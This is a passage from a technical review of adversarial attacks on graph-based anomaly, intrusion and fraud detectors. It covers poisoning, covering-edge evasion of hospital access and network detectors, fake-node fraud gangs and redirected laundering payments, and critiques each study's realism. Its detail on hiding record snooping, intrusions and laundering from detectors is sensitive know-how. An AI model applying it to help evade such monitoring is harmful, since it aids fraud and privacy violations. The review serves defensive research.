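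The targets were test nodes that each detector had classed as anomalous before the attack. Changing 2% of edges cut the sum of GAL's predicted anomaly probabilities for the targets by about 25% on both Bitcoin-Alpha and Wikivote. For ReFeX, the sum fell by 33% on Bitcoin-Alpha with 50 edges changed and by 56% on Wikivote with 100, again about 2% of the edges.

A fall of 25% may not be enough to hide a target. A target with a score of 0.9 would drop to about 0.68, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it. The ReFeX result on Wikivote is more serious, because the same target would drop to about 0.40, below the threshold.

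Zhu and colleagues argue that an analyst has no reason to be suspicious because the attack leaves overall accuracy nearly intact. But on Wikivote, ReFeX's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.66, which an analyst who checks accuracy regularly should notice.

The source of the labels is a bigger problem. GAL and ReFeX need labelled examples, and the datasets had none, so the researchers ran OddBall and labelled its high-scoring nodes as anomalous. Both detectors thus learned to imitate OddBall, and ReFeX even takes the same egonet counts as input, which helps explain why an attack on OddBall also affected them. The experiment is weak evidence about detectors that learned from confirmed fraud, because those may depend on quite different signals.

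### How noticeable are the changes?

Poisoning can fail if the altered graph looks wrong to the analyst. Zhu and colleagues checked for this with a permutation test on the neighbour counts $N$ and egonet edge counts $E$. The test pools the values from before and after the attack, reshuffles them 100,000 times, and records how often the two shuffled groups differ in their means by at least as much as the real ones. If this share, the p-value, is very small, chance is a poor explanation for the shift. They used the largest attacks on 30 targets and ran five trials per network:

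| Network | p-values for N | p-values for E |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.66–0.75 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Blogcatalog | 0.65–0.72 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Wikivote | 0.56–0.58 | 0.005–0.02 |

At the 1% level, the attack passes 14 of the 15 tests on $E$, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it mostly goes unnoticed. But at the more usual 5% level, it fails in all ten trials on Bitcoin-Alpha and Wikivote and passes only on Blogcatalog.

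The test on $N$ is also easy to pass because it compares only means. The mean number of neighbours is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, so the test registers only the net change in the number of edges. An attacker who adds 50 edges and removes 50 others leaves the mean unchanged, whichever edges they pick. Neither test checks individual edges, so a few bizarre ones, the kind that Xu and colleagues worry about, would pass too.

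The test is in one way harder for the attacker than a real attack would be, because it compares the poisoned graph with a clean copy. An analyst who had that copy could list the edges that differ. More realistically, the analyst would have last month's graph, and the attacker's changes would be mixed in with a month of ordinary ones.

The attack on graph neural networks was easier to spot on Citeseer than on Cora. In the extended study, the p-values for node degrees were 0.003 or lower in all five trials on Citeseer, but ranged from 0.09 to 0.55 on Cora. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low values on Citeseer to the 25% budget and to how few edges the network has.

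### Robust regression helps only slightly

Least squares gives a lot of influence to points far from the line, which suggests fitting the line in a way that resists outliers. Zhu and colleagues tried two methods. Huber regression replaces the squared error with

$$\rho(t) = \begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}t^2 & \text{if } |t| \le k\\ k|t| - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 & \text{if } |t| > k\end{cases}$$

so that beyond a distance $k$, the penalty grows in proportion to the error $t$ instead of its square. RANSAC fits lines to small random samples of the points and keeps the one that most points agree with. On Bitcoin-Alpha and Wikivote, with ten targets per attack, both methods reduced the effect only slightly.

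The star example suggests why. Suppose the attacker adds 38 edges to each of the 30 stars, expecting the fitted line to rise, but the analyst uses a method that keeps the line where it was. Each target then overshoots the line and scores about 2.7 instead of nearly 0, still far below the original 8.4. Robust regression keeps the line in place, but most of the fall in the score comes from the change in the target's own egonet.

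Even this slight benefit may be an overestimate, since the attack was designed against ordinary least squares. An adaptive attacker could target the robust regression instead.

### Random-walk detectors and indirect changes

A random-walk detector treats a node as anomalous if a walker who follows edges at random, and sometimes jumps back to a starting point, would seldom reach it. Lai, Waniek and colleagues (2023), in *Coupled-Space Attacks against Random-Walk-based Anomaly Detection*, studied two versions. One works on an existing graph, such as one linking papers to their authors, and treats an author as anomalous if the walker rarely gets from one of their papers to another. The other builds its own graph by linking items with similar features, such as network connections of similar duration and protocol.

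In the second version, the attacker can alter edges only indirectly, by changing the features that determine them. Lai and colleagues also assume that the targets need their own features to do harm, so the attacker may change only the features of other items.

The detector's scores come from the vector $\mathbf{s}$ of how often the walker visits each node:

$$\mathbf{s} = (1-\alpha)\mathbf{P}\mathbf{s} + \alpha\mathbf{r} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbf{s} = \alpha\left(\mathbf{I} - (1-\alpha)\mathbf{P}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{r}$$

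Here $\mathbf{P}$ holds the probabilities of moving between nodes, $\alpha$ is the chance of a jump, and $\mathbf{r}$ sets where the walker lands after a jump. The formula on the right again turns the two-level problem into a single-level one. Because inverting a large matrix is slow, Lai and colleagues also tried alternating between one step of the walk and one step of the attack.

Finding a successful attack within a given budget is provably NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This does little to protect a defender, because an attacker doesn't need the best solution. The table shows the share of targets missing from the detector's list of most suspicious nodes under the formula-based attack. A budget of 100% allows as many edge changes as the targets have links in total.

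| Data | List length | No attack | 40% budget | 100% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and authors | top 5% | 56% | 94% | 100% |
| Papers and authors | top 10% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| Magazine reviews | top 5% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| Magazine reviews | top 10% | 38% | 74% | 86% |
| Network connections | top 5% | 4.5% | 62% | 87.5% |
| Handwritten digits | top 10% | 0% | 51.5% | 99.5% |

These rates include targets that the detector already missed before the attack, so some overstate the attack's effect. For the magazine reviews, the 86% in the top-5% row means that the attack hid only 12 of every 26 targets the detector had caught, assuming it exposed none that the detector had missed. Rows where the rate was near zero before the attack are better evidence. The choice of edges mattered much more than their number. On the network connections, adding random edges at the full budget raised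 the share of missed targets only from 4.5% to 8.5%.

For the feature attack, Lai and colleagues first compute changes to the graph that an attacker could not make directly. They then adjust the features of the items involved until the detector builds a graph similar to the altered one. This usually hid more targets than changing randomly chosen items.

The altered network connections also lowered the targets' scores in three detectors that use no graph. Scores fell by 25–48% with an isolation forest, which isolates unusual items by random splits, and by 25–34% with an autoencoder. They fell by only 4–6% with ECOD, which scores items by how extreme each feature value is. The targets' own features had not changed, so the falls came entirely from what the detectors learned from other items. A simpler version of the attack, which used the graph only to pick the items, sometimes raised the isolation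 forest's scores by about 10%.

### Temporal graphs

Security teams often work with streams of events, where old edges lose influence as new ones arrive. *LORETTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2026) poisons models of such streams. The attacker sees only the training data, trains no stand-in model and knows nothing about the victim model's design. The attack removes influential edges, ranked by measures such as node degree, and replaces them with adversarial negatives, which are false edges between nodes that were active at about the same time but had never interacted. The replacements keep each node's number of links roughly the same.

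With a perturbation rate of 30%, the attack reduced performance by an average of 29.5% across four models and four datasets. The attacker didn't need to see all the training data. When the attacker saw only a fifth of the data on Wikipedia page edits, one model's score fell from 80.5% to between 57% and 63%. Some versions of the attack were less effective when the attacker saw more data.

However, these experiments tested link prediction, not anomaly detection. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is high when the model ranks the true next partner near the top of a list of candidates. The same poisoning might well harm a detector that flags improbable links, but Pal and colleagues did not measure whether such a detector would miss more intrusions or raise more false alarms. The attack also lowers accuracy in general rather than trying to hide a particular link, and few intruders could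 rewrite nearly a third of a company's logs.

The study uses anomaly detectors only to look for the injected edges. Pal and colleagues ran four of them on the poisoned data and call the attack practically undetectable because none achieved both precision and recall above 0.7, but that seems too strong. On messages between students, AnoEdge-G found 84% of the injected edges in one version of the attack, with a precision of 0.65. F-FADE found about 45% in a different version, and 98% of the edges it flagged were false, so an analyst could have removed those with very little harm to the real data. However, the method used to set the thresholds gave the detectors some advantage, because it requires knowing which edges are false.

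## How many extra connections hide a malicious one from a trained detector?

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still add connections to the graph that a trained detector is about to score. On login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, two to ten added connections were enough to hide nearly every malicious login that the detectors had caught. On a hospital's access logs, ten added connections hid a little under half. Both results assume that the attacker knows the detector's weights and can see the whole graph.

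### The cover has to pass as well

The hospital detector gives each access a score that is high when the access looks normal, and flags it if the score falls below a threshold $\tau$. Let $(u^*, v^*)$ be the target access, by staff member $u^*$ to record $v^*$, and let $C$ be the set of covering edges. Xu and colleagues count the attack as a success only if, in the graph $G'$ that contains all of these edges,

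$$s_{G'}(u^*, v^*) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad s_{G'}(u, v) > \tau \;\text{ for every } (u,v) \in C$$

BinarizedAttack has no equivalent of the second condition, which can rule out the records that would help most.

The attacker gets around this with a greedy gradient search that, at each step, considers only new accesses the detector would not flag. Each added access changes what looks normal for that staff member, so opening a record that would have triggered an alert at the start can later go unflagged.

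In one example, a nurse had opened only infants' records, and the target access was to the record of a man over 70 with anaemia, kidney disease and a fever. The detector gave this access a probability of about 0.001. The search first added accesses to the records of women who had just given birth, then women of other ages with more general complaints, and finally men over 60. After 20 of these covering accesses, the detector accepted the target access.

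### The hospital results

Xu and colleagues split the logs into 50 weekly graphs. They trained a two-layer GCN on each week's graph and attacked it on the next week's, with 100 targets each time. The table also includes a simpler heuristic attack that doesn't use the gradient.

| Covering accesses | Gradient attack succeeds, all targets | Gradient attack succeeds, detected targets only | Heuristic: target passes | Heuristic: target and all cover pass |
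|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | – | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 49% | 12% |
| 5 | 51% | 34% | 66% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 47% | 78% | 14% |
| 20 | 70% | 59% | 89% | 12% |
| 50 | 77% | 70% | 96% | 9% |

All columns except the third include the 25% of targets that the detector missed without any attack. The third excludes them, on the assumption that the attack never exposed a target the detector had missed. In that column, two accesses hid a fifth of the targets detected without the attack, and increasing the number from 20 to 50 hid only another tenth. With 50, the detector still caught three in ten.

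The average member of staff opened about 16 records in a week, so opening ten more would raise the total by nearly two thirds, and opening 50 more would roughly quadruple it. The proportional increase was probably smaller for the attackers in the experiment, because the sampling favoured frequent users. The detector judges each access separately, so the attack isn't designed to keep the total down. A simple check on how many records each person opens might catch the larger attacks.

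Xu and colleagues simulated the snooping they used as targets, because hospitals rarely share real cases. They paired staff with randomly chosen records, which tends to produce combinations that look odd. They also simulated staff opening the week's most frequently opened record, as might happen when a celebrity is admitted. Even without an attack, the detector caught only 47% of accesses of this second kind, so a curious employee could often avoid detection without adding any connections.

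### Choosing cover without the gradient

The heuristic picks cover records that resemble both the target and the records the attacker has already opened, giving the second resemblance three times the weight. Two records count as similar if many of the same staff have opened them. This cover hid the target more often than the gradient attack did, but the detector flagged much of the cover. With ten covering accesses, fewer than half went unflagged. The whole attempt succeeded less often than making the target access alone, because flagged cover can expose an attacker whose target access would have gone unnoticed.

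The heuristic's success rate with ten covering accesses against the same detector is 14% in the same study's main results but 32% in an appendix, so the exact size of this failure is uncertain. Both rates are well below the gradient attack's 60%.

Simpler detectors gave a different result. The Katz index scores an access by counting the routes through the graph between the staff member and the record, with less weight on longer routes. Matrix factorisation approximates the adjacency matrix by multiplying two smaller matrices, and treats accesses that the approximation does not predict as suspicious. Xu and colleagues tested both types of cover on these detectors, again counting targets that were missed beforehand:

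| Detector | No attack | Cover computed against the GNN: 10 | 50 | Heuristic cover: 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz index | 17% | 10% | 26% | 40% | 67% |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 24% | 8% | 14% | 59% | 91% |
| Matrix factorisation | 35% | 15% | 8% | 36% | 10% |

Covering accesses computed against the GNN worked poorly against other detectors. With 50 accesses, they hid 59–71% of the targets, but the new detector usually flagged at least one covering access. The heuristic did much better on two of the three detectors. To use it, an attacker needs to know who opened what but doesn't need access to the model.

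A greedy gradient search aimed directly at the Katz index succeeded 59% of the time with 50 covering accesses, compared with 67% for the heuristic. The greedy search therefore doesn't always find the best cover, and a fully informed attacker might do better than the gradient results suggest.

Few employees could see everyone's accesses, so Xu and colleagues had the attacker plan the attack using only part of the graph and then carry it out on the full one. With 10% of accesses visible, the attack succeeded 27% of the time with two covering accesses and 10% with 50, compared with 25% with none. With 30% visible, the success rate peaked at 36% with five covering accesses and fell to about 23% with 50. Results were similar whether the attacker knew mostly about accesses close to their own work or about a random sample.

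Adding more covering accesses hurts the attacker here because the attacker can no longer be sure that each one will pass. With 30% of the graph visible and 50 covering accesses, about 95% of them passed. If each passed or failed independently, all 50 would pass only 8% of the time (0.95^50). The actual rate was higher because the failures were concentrated in some of the attacks.

### Why poisoning mostly failed at the hospital

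For the poisoning attack, Xu and colleagues planted accesses in one week's training data that resembled a target access in the following week. They first trained the detector on clean data and used its embeddings to measure the resemblance:

$$d = \lVert \mathbf{g}_u - \mathbf{g}_{u^*}\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{g}_v - \mathbf{g}_{v^*}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_u$ and $\mathbf{g}_v$ are the embeddings of a staff member and a record in the training week, and the starred versions are the embeddings of those in the target access. The attack adds the pairs with the smallest $d$, up to a limit for each staff member and record, and the detector then trains on them as normal accesses.

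This attacker had powers that no real employee would have. The attacker could use any colleague's login, knew the following week's logs in advance, and could plant accesses that the detector would flag. If poisoning failed even with those powers, there would be no need to test a realistic attacker.

It mostly failed. The table compares poisoning with evasion at the hospital and on the Los Alamos data. All rates include targets the detector missed beforehand, and a dash means the study did not test that number.

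| Added edges | Hospital, evasion | Hospital, poisoning | Los Alamos, evasion | Los Alamos, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 26% | 13% | 12% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% | 100% | 17% |
| 100 | – | 27% | – | 56% |
| 1,000 | – | 29% | – | 64% |
| 10,000 | – | 41% | – | 75% |

Planting ten thousand accesses, equal to 12% of a normal week's total, hid about 19% of the targets that the hospital detector would otherwise have caught. Evasion with two covering accesses hid roughly the same share.

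One reason is that the genuine data outweighed the planted accesses. Adding one illegitimate access to the training data for every ten real ones reduced the share of illegitimate accesses the detector caught only from 77.5% to 77.1%. The detector still flagged most of the planted accesses as illegitimate, even after training on them as normal.

Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each planted access more weight in training. With a weight of 1,000, 100 planted accesses raised the success rate to 59%. The planted accesses were therefore well chosen, but too few to matter at normal weight. At the higher weight, they counted as much as 100,000 ordinary accesses, which is more than the hospital logs in a week, and an attacker cannot set that weight.

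The other likely reason is that many patients stay for less than a week, so the records in the scored week are largely new. The attacker usually cannot plant an access to the target record because it doesn't exist yet. They can only try to teach the detector a general pattern, such as pharmacy staff opening infants' records.

### When evasion is easier than poisoning

The Los Alamos data partly tests this second reason, because the same computers appear in training and in scoring. The logs cover 58 days and include 518 malicious logins among about 45 million events. Xu and colleagues attacked Euler, using one graph for each half-hour of logs. Planting 100 edges hid half of the malicious logins that Euler would have caught, while planting 100 edges in the hospital data hid almost none.

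The attack also did more harm to the detector's overall performance. Euler's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.988, which means that the share of malicious–normal pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 1.2%. A security team that regularly tests its detector on known attacks might notice the drop.

This supports the idea that poisoning works better when nodes recur, but doesn't prove it, because the two experiments also used different models, time windows and kinds of targets. The targets differed because the Los Alamos logins came from a real exercise in which a team attacked the network.

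Evasion still took far fewer covering edges on the Los Alamos data than at the hospital. Five raised the success rate to 99.8%, and ten hid every target. One possible reason is that a computer has fewer links in half an hour than a busy nurse has in a week, so each new link has more influence. The hospital detector also relies on information the attacker can't change, such as diagnoses and job roles. Without any node features, its AUC drops from 0.91 to 0.76.

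Evasion is easier than poisoning when a detector trains on earlier data and the planted edges are gone by the time it scores the target. A covering edge changes the target's embedding directly, while a planted edge has to shift model weights that thousands of genuine edges also influence. The difference is smaller when nodes from the training data reappear in the data being scored. There is little or no difference with OddBall, because it refits to the graph it scores.

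Poisoning a detector might let the attacker repeat the access week after week, whereas covering edges help only if they fall in the same scoring period as the target. These experiments did not measure this possible advantage of poisoning. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals keep the dates of their training and scoring periods secret.

### Three network detectors under attack

Zhao and Hassan ran the covering-edge attack in 2026 on Euler, Argus and VGRNN, using four datasets. VGRNN is a general model of changing graphs that other researchers had adapted for intrusion detection. In four of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, the detector flagged no malicious connections even without the attack, so the table shows only the other eight. The rates count only connections that the detector had flagged without the attack. OpTC comes from a simulated company network, and CI-2017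 is laboratory traffic with scripted attacks.

| Detector and data | Flagged connections | 2 edges | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, Los Alamos | 352 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, Los Alamos | 371 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, CI-2017 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, Los Alamos | 407 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, OpTC | 1,059 | 32% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
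| Argus, OpTC | 1,053 | 14% | 52% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, OpTC | 96 | 13% | 25% | 63% | 90% | 94% |
| Argus, CI-2017 | 145 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding two covering edges hid every flagged connection in three combinations, and adding 20 did so in six. One of the three, VGRNN on CI-2017, is weak evidence because VGRNN had flagged only three connections there.

The attack's 94% success rate against VGRNN on OpTC may understate the detector's resistance. Zhao and Hassan left out another 126 malicious connections because the attack could find no covering edge to insert. If VGRNN had flagged all of them and they counted as failed attacks, the success rate with 50 edges would be about 41%.

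Argus completely resisted the added connections on CI-2017, but its average precision there was 0.002, so it was close to useless at separating attacks from normal traffic.

A poor detector can be hard to evade. In *Are We There Yet?*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on the same three detectors, using the Los Alamos data, OpTC and traffic from a large organisation. On the Los Alamos data, two covering edges hid every target from Euler and Argus, and five hid every target from VGRNN. On the organisation's traffic, even with 50 edges, only 4% of targets escaped VGRNN, 21% escaped Argus and none escaped Euler, including any that the detectors had missed before the edges were added.

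The detectors raised so many false alarms on this traffic that they flagged the covering edges that would have helped hide the malicious one. The ones they didn't flag hid almost nothing. In one simulated attack, Argus flagged 528 malicious events and about 1.5 million normal ones. A detector that flagged every connection would be impossible to evade by this measure, but it would be useless to analysts.

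Even this resistance may depend on the detectors' settings. Zhao and Hassan used the same traffic, and three of the four combinations in which the detector flagged nothing came from it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the detectors flagged 96–97% of the malicious connections before the attack. The two studies could easily have had very different thresholds, because Wang and colleagues tuned their detectors on the test data, while Euler and Argus set their thresholds from random samples.

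Neither study tested the detectors Pikachu or Anomal-E, because the attack needs a gradient with respect to the edges and these detectors don't provide one. Zhao and Hassan warn that this is not evidence of robustness. The covering-edge attack also doesn't work on GIDS-Lite, a simple detector they built without a graph encoder, but GIDS-Lite was vulnerable to a different attack.

### What if the attacker doesn't have the model?

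The network results are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the detector's internals, so Zhao and Hassan treat the small budgets as a sign of how few extra edges evasion can require under the best conditions for the attacker. An attacker who had to guess those internals would probably need more edges or fail more often.

They also cite a black-box attack on the Los Alamos data, from a later version of the study by Wang and colleagues, as a sign that weaker attackers can succeed. The figures from *Are We There Yet?* cannot support that conclusion, because that paper describes its attacks as white-box and uses the same gradient method.

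The transfer test by Xu and colleagues on the Los Alamos data comes closer to an attacker who has the wrong model. They computed covering edges against Euler, then scored the graph with the Katz index, which missed 56% of the malicious logins without any covering edges. The success rate rose to 65% with five covering edges, fell to 38% with 20, and rose to 68% with 50. With 20, nearly 95% of the malicious logins went undetected, but the Katz index flagged about 9% of the covering edges, enough to make most of the attacks fail.

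There is little other evidence. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *GIANT* that most robustness tests of graph-based intrusion detectors alter only the traffic's features, not the graph's structure.

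## Do the attacks still work when the attacker can only act as an ordinary user?

Many attacks still work, though the damage varies a lot between detectors. On botnet traffic, adding one harmless connection from each compromised endpoint made one detector miss most of the malicious connections. In simulated bank data, launderers who redirected half of their own transfers lowered a detector's average precision by about a fifth. The attackers in these experiments can't edit the graph directly, but some know far more than a real user would.

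### From edges to events

Real attackers open accounts, make payments or send traffic from machines they control, and the defender's software builds a graph from the records of these events. Attackers never edit the adjacency matrix directly, so an attack that alters the graph is realistic only if some set of valid events would produce the altered graph. Security researchers call these limits on the possible changes problem-space constraints.

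*Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) sets out four constraints for network traffic. The attacker must use only actions available to them, the original intrusion must still work, and the added traffic must look genuine to a person who checks it and get past any filters in front of the detector.

In practice, an ordinary user can only add edges. To remove a connection, an intruder would have to break into the equipment that records the traffic. Forging another machine's address could create edges between computers the attacker doesn't control, but many networks block forged addresses, so Venturi and colleagues left that attack out of their experiments. In payment networks, a bank's customer can't erase a settled transaction either. Most ordinary users therefore couldn't make the edge deletions that helped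 hide Wikipedia users from OddBall.

A single event also changes several features at once. Suppose an account has made ten payments of 10 units each, and would look less suspicious to the detector if its average payment were 5. The owner can't change past payments, but could lower the average to 4.9 by making 13 new payments of 1 unit. This would also raise the number of payments from 10 to 23 and the total from 100 to 113, and either change might look suspicious. The attacker therefore has to find real transactions that produce the feature values they want, which *The Feature-Space Illusion* (Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy, 2026) calls the inverse feature-mapping problem.

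Researchers studied such attacks before graph neural networks became common in security. Chen, Nadji and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, attacked Pleiades, which finds botnets by grouping the non-existent domain names that infected computers look up. Extra look-ups from the infected computers could distort the groups, and even attackers who knew little about the system could evade it with little effort. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, attacked detectors that use provenance graphs, which record how the programs on a computer start one another and use files. They added activity that resembled ordinary programs and evaded the detectors every time on public datasets, without changing the attack itself.

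### One extra connection per endpoint

Venturi and colleagues attacked two detectors built on GraphSAGE, a GNN designed to handle nodes that were absent during training. E-GraphSAGE treats each pair of IP address and port as a node, and classifies each recorded connection between nodes as malicious or harmless. LineGraphSAGE turns each connection into a node and links two nodes if their connections share an endpoint.

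The attacker knows the addresses of some machines and that a GNN monitors the network, but can't see the model or the graph. They open 1 to 20 harmless connections from every compromised endpoint to random destinations.

Before the attack, E-GraphSAGE detected an average of 93% of the malicious connections from five botnets. When the attacker added one connection per endpoint, it missed most of them. LineGraphSAGE was more robust, but in most of the botnet tests it detected fewer than half of the malicious connections once the attacker added more than five connections per endpoint.

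Adding one connection per endpoint is a large change, because each port on an infected machine counts as a separate endpoint. For the Neris botnet, the attacker had to add 13,755 connections to hide 20,284 malicious ones. For three of the other four botnets, the attacker had to add almost as many harmless connections as there were malicious ones.

The attack had no effect on the classifiers trained on denial-of-service traffic from another dataset. Venturi and colleagues suggest that the attacker's 202 endpoints were too few. That can't be the whole explanation, because at 20 connections per endpoint the attacker was adding 0.87 harmless connections for each malicious one, compared with 0.68 for Neris.

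Two variants worked less well. When the attacker sent extra malicious traffic instead of harmless traffic, detection usually fell at first, but for some types of attack it rose again as the added traffic formed a pattern the classifier recognised. Contacting a single endpoint that was new to the graph had almost no effect, but with 1,000 new endpoints and 20 connections to each, E-GraphSAGE's detection rate fell close to zero for nearly every attack type. LineGraphSAGE mostly withstood this.

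Using a graph did help against a different attack, in which the attacker padded the malicious connections with extra time, bytes and packets. A random forest (a classifier that uses no graph) ended up catching only about 10% of the botnet traffic. The performance of the two GNNs hardly changed, although they were vulnerable to changes in what surrounded those connections.

The tests were easier for the detector than a real network would be. Each classifier looked for only one type of attack, and there was one malicious connection for every ten harmless ones. Galli, Venturi and colleagues have since trained a version of E-GraphSAGE to resist added connections (*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, 2025).

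Random destinations are also a weak choice for an attacker who can plan. Zhao and colleagues argue that random changes make the adversary too simple, while many other studies assume impossible access to the network or its complete graph. Their attack, GIANT, tries to avoid both problems by leaving existing traffic alone and injecting new connections, without assuming how the defender builds the graph. It arranges the connections into a hypothetical line graph of its own, then chooses each new connection's endpoints and adjusts its features, balancing damage against the risk of looking unusual. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on data from connected devices and cloud systems, the attack transferred between detectors that build their graphs differently. *REAL-IoT* (2025) found that GNN intrusion detectors performed worse under realistic attacks and changing traffic than on standard benchmarks.

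### Fraud gangs that add new nodes

Fraudsters who can't alter other people's links can still open accounts or post reviews. Choi and colleagues built MonTi, an attack in which a gang adds fake nodes so that a fraud detector classifies the gang's existing fraudulent nodes as legitimate. The attacker sees the whole graph and some of the labels but not the detector, so they train a stand-in model and design the attack against that.

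Earlier attacks added one node at a time and gave each the same number of links. MonTi uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to generate the features and links of all the fake nodes together, so it can give some nodes more links than others and design them to work as a group. The number of fake nodes is about 5% of the number of nodes in the gang and its direct neighbourhood on the news and review graphs, and 20% on the insurance graph, with a cap for large gangs.

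The table shows the results with a plain GCN as the stand-in. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN are fraud detectors that select which neighbours to use, and GAGA combines neighbours in groups. The last column counts only frauds that the detector caught before the attack. Its figures are based on the assumption that the attack did not lead the detector to catch any frauds it had previously missed.

| Data | Detector | Missed before | Missed after | Detected frauds hidden |
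|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | CARE-GNN | 48% | 88% | 78% |
| News articles | PC-GNN | 56% | 89% | 76% |
| News articles | GAGA | 22% | 41% | 25% |
| Reviews | CARE-GNN | 30% | 56% | 37% |
| Reviews | PC-GNN | 59% | 94% | 86% |
| Reviews | GAGA | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| Insurance claims | CARE-GNN | 16% | 19% | 3% |
| Insurance claims | PC-GNN | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| Insurance claims | GAGA | 16% | 27% | 14% |

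GAGA was the most robust detector on news and reviews but the least robust on insurance claims. The attack did less damage to PC-GNN on reviews than the 94% suggests, because the detector was missing 59% of the frauds before the attack.

Much of the attack's effect on the news graph didn't depend on which links it added. When Choi and colleagues replaced the chosen links with random ones, CARE-GNN still missed 80% of the frauds, compared with 89% under the full attack in the same test. Features mattered more against GAGA, which missed 26% of the frauds when the attack copied features from random real articles and 44% under the full attack.

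Large gangs were easier to hide. CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48% to 59% for groups of up to ten nodes, counting direct neighbours, and from 55% to 99% for groups of more than 1,000. Part of this difference arises because the budget allowed the smallest groups only one fake node each.

MonTi outputs links and lists of numbers, which an attacker would still have to turn into articles, reviews or claims. In the news graph, two articles are linked if several of the same users tweeted both. To link a fake article to a particular story, a gang would need several users who tweeted that story to tweet the article too, which would also link it to other stories the same users had tweeted. The experiment shows that some altered graph fools the detector, but a gang might be unable to produce that graph. The gangs are also partly artificial, because the researchers formed them by grouping fraudulent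 nodes with shared metadata or relations.

### Payments on a blockchain

On Ethereum, a public blockchain, anyone can open an address and send money to any other, but each transaction incurs a fee and is permanently recorded. Frankart and colleagues built an attack that uses the detector's gradients to choose transactions, limited to those the network would treat as valid. When a fraud ring has several accounts, the attack focuses on the accounts that are hardest to hide.

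One study tested seven types of GNN on 633,244 real transactions among 30,231 addresses. Against GATv2, which uses attention, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time with only two or three transactions, whose cost was negligible compared with the proceeds of the fraud. If that rate includes fraudsters that GATv2 had already missed, the attack's own effect was smaller. GraphSAGE resisted 85.2% of the attacks and also detected fraud very well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905.

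Attacks designed against one type of GNN often failed against another. A fraudster who had to guess which detector an exchange uses would therefore probably succeed less often than these figures suggest.

### Launderers who redirect their own transfers

One bank account often pays another many times, but an ordinary adjacency matrix shows these payments as a single edge, so an attack on the matrix can't redirect one payment and leave the others. *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* (Heijmans, 2026) solves this with an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment. Each column holds −1 in the sender's row and +1 in the recipient's.

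To search for the best changes, the attack replaces these whole numbers with probabilities:

$$\hat B_{ij} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if account } i \text{ sent payment } j\\ 1-p_j & \text{if } i \text{ was the original recipient}\\ p_j\,Q_{ji} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$p_j$ is the probability of redirecting payment $j$, and $Q_{ji}$ is the probability that account $i$ becomes the new recipient if it is redirected. The sum of all $p_j$ cannot exceed the budget. Once the probabilities converge, the attack samples a set of graphs from them and keeps the one that does the most harm.

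Heijmans tested the attack on artificial graphs with about 49,000 payments, in which the detector had to recognise 11 patterns associated with laundering, such as money moving in a circle. Redirecting 10% of the payments cut average precision from 99% to 80%, but no launderer could redirect payments all over a bank. Part of the fall may also come from the scoring, which uses the labels from the original graph. If the attack breaks a circle of five accounts, a detector that correctly stops reporting the circle is marked wrong.

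A larger study by Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, fixed both problems. It used IBM's simulated bank data and a detector that labels each transfer as legal or illicit. Launderers could redirect only their own illicit transfers, and only to other accounts involved in laundering. They couldn't add transfers or change amounts or dates, and a redirected transfer still counted as illicit. The table compares this attacker with one who could redirect any transfer to any account.

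| What the attacker may redirect | Share redirected | Relative fall in average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Own illicit transfers, to criminal accounts | up to 5% of illicit transfers | under 5% |
| Own illicit transfers, to criminal accounts | 50% of illicit transfers | up to about 20% |
| Any payment, to any account | 10% of all payments | 39–70% |
| Any payment, chosen at random | 10% of all payments | 19–64% |

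The percentages in the middle column represent very different numbers of payments. In one dataset, half of the illicit transfers in the test period is about 800 payments, while a tenth of all payments is about 86,000. The last row also shows that much of the damage from the unrestricted attack needed no planning.

The restricted attacker reduced the average precision of another GNN, Multi-PNA, by about 3% on one dataset and 24% on the other.

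The restrictions are still too loose in some ways. The attacker knows the detector's weights and coordinates thousands of criminal accounts, which in reality would belong to many separate groups. The attack also doesn't have to keep the flow of money consistent. If X pays Y and Y passes the money to Z, the attack can redirect X's payment to someone else and leave Y forwarding money it never received.

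In another respect, the restrictions may be too tight, because a real launderer can make new payments to honest shops and customers. These might dilute an account's embedding much more than links to other criminals do. The 20% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what real launderers could achieve.

### Flooding the detector with false alarms

An attacker can also try to make harmless activity look malicious, so that analysts stop trusting the alerts. *Towards Problem Space-constrained Adversarial Attacks against Graph Neural Network* (Mouzaoui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the detector E-GraphSAGE with traffic from connected devices. The attacker controls one endpoint and adds connections one at a time, each time picking the one that most increases the detector's error on harmless traffic.

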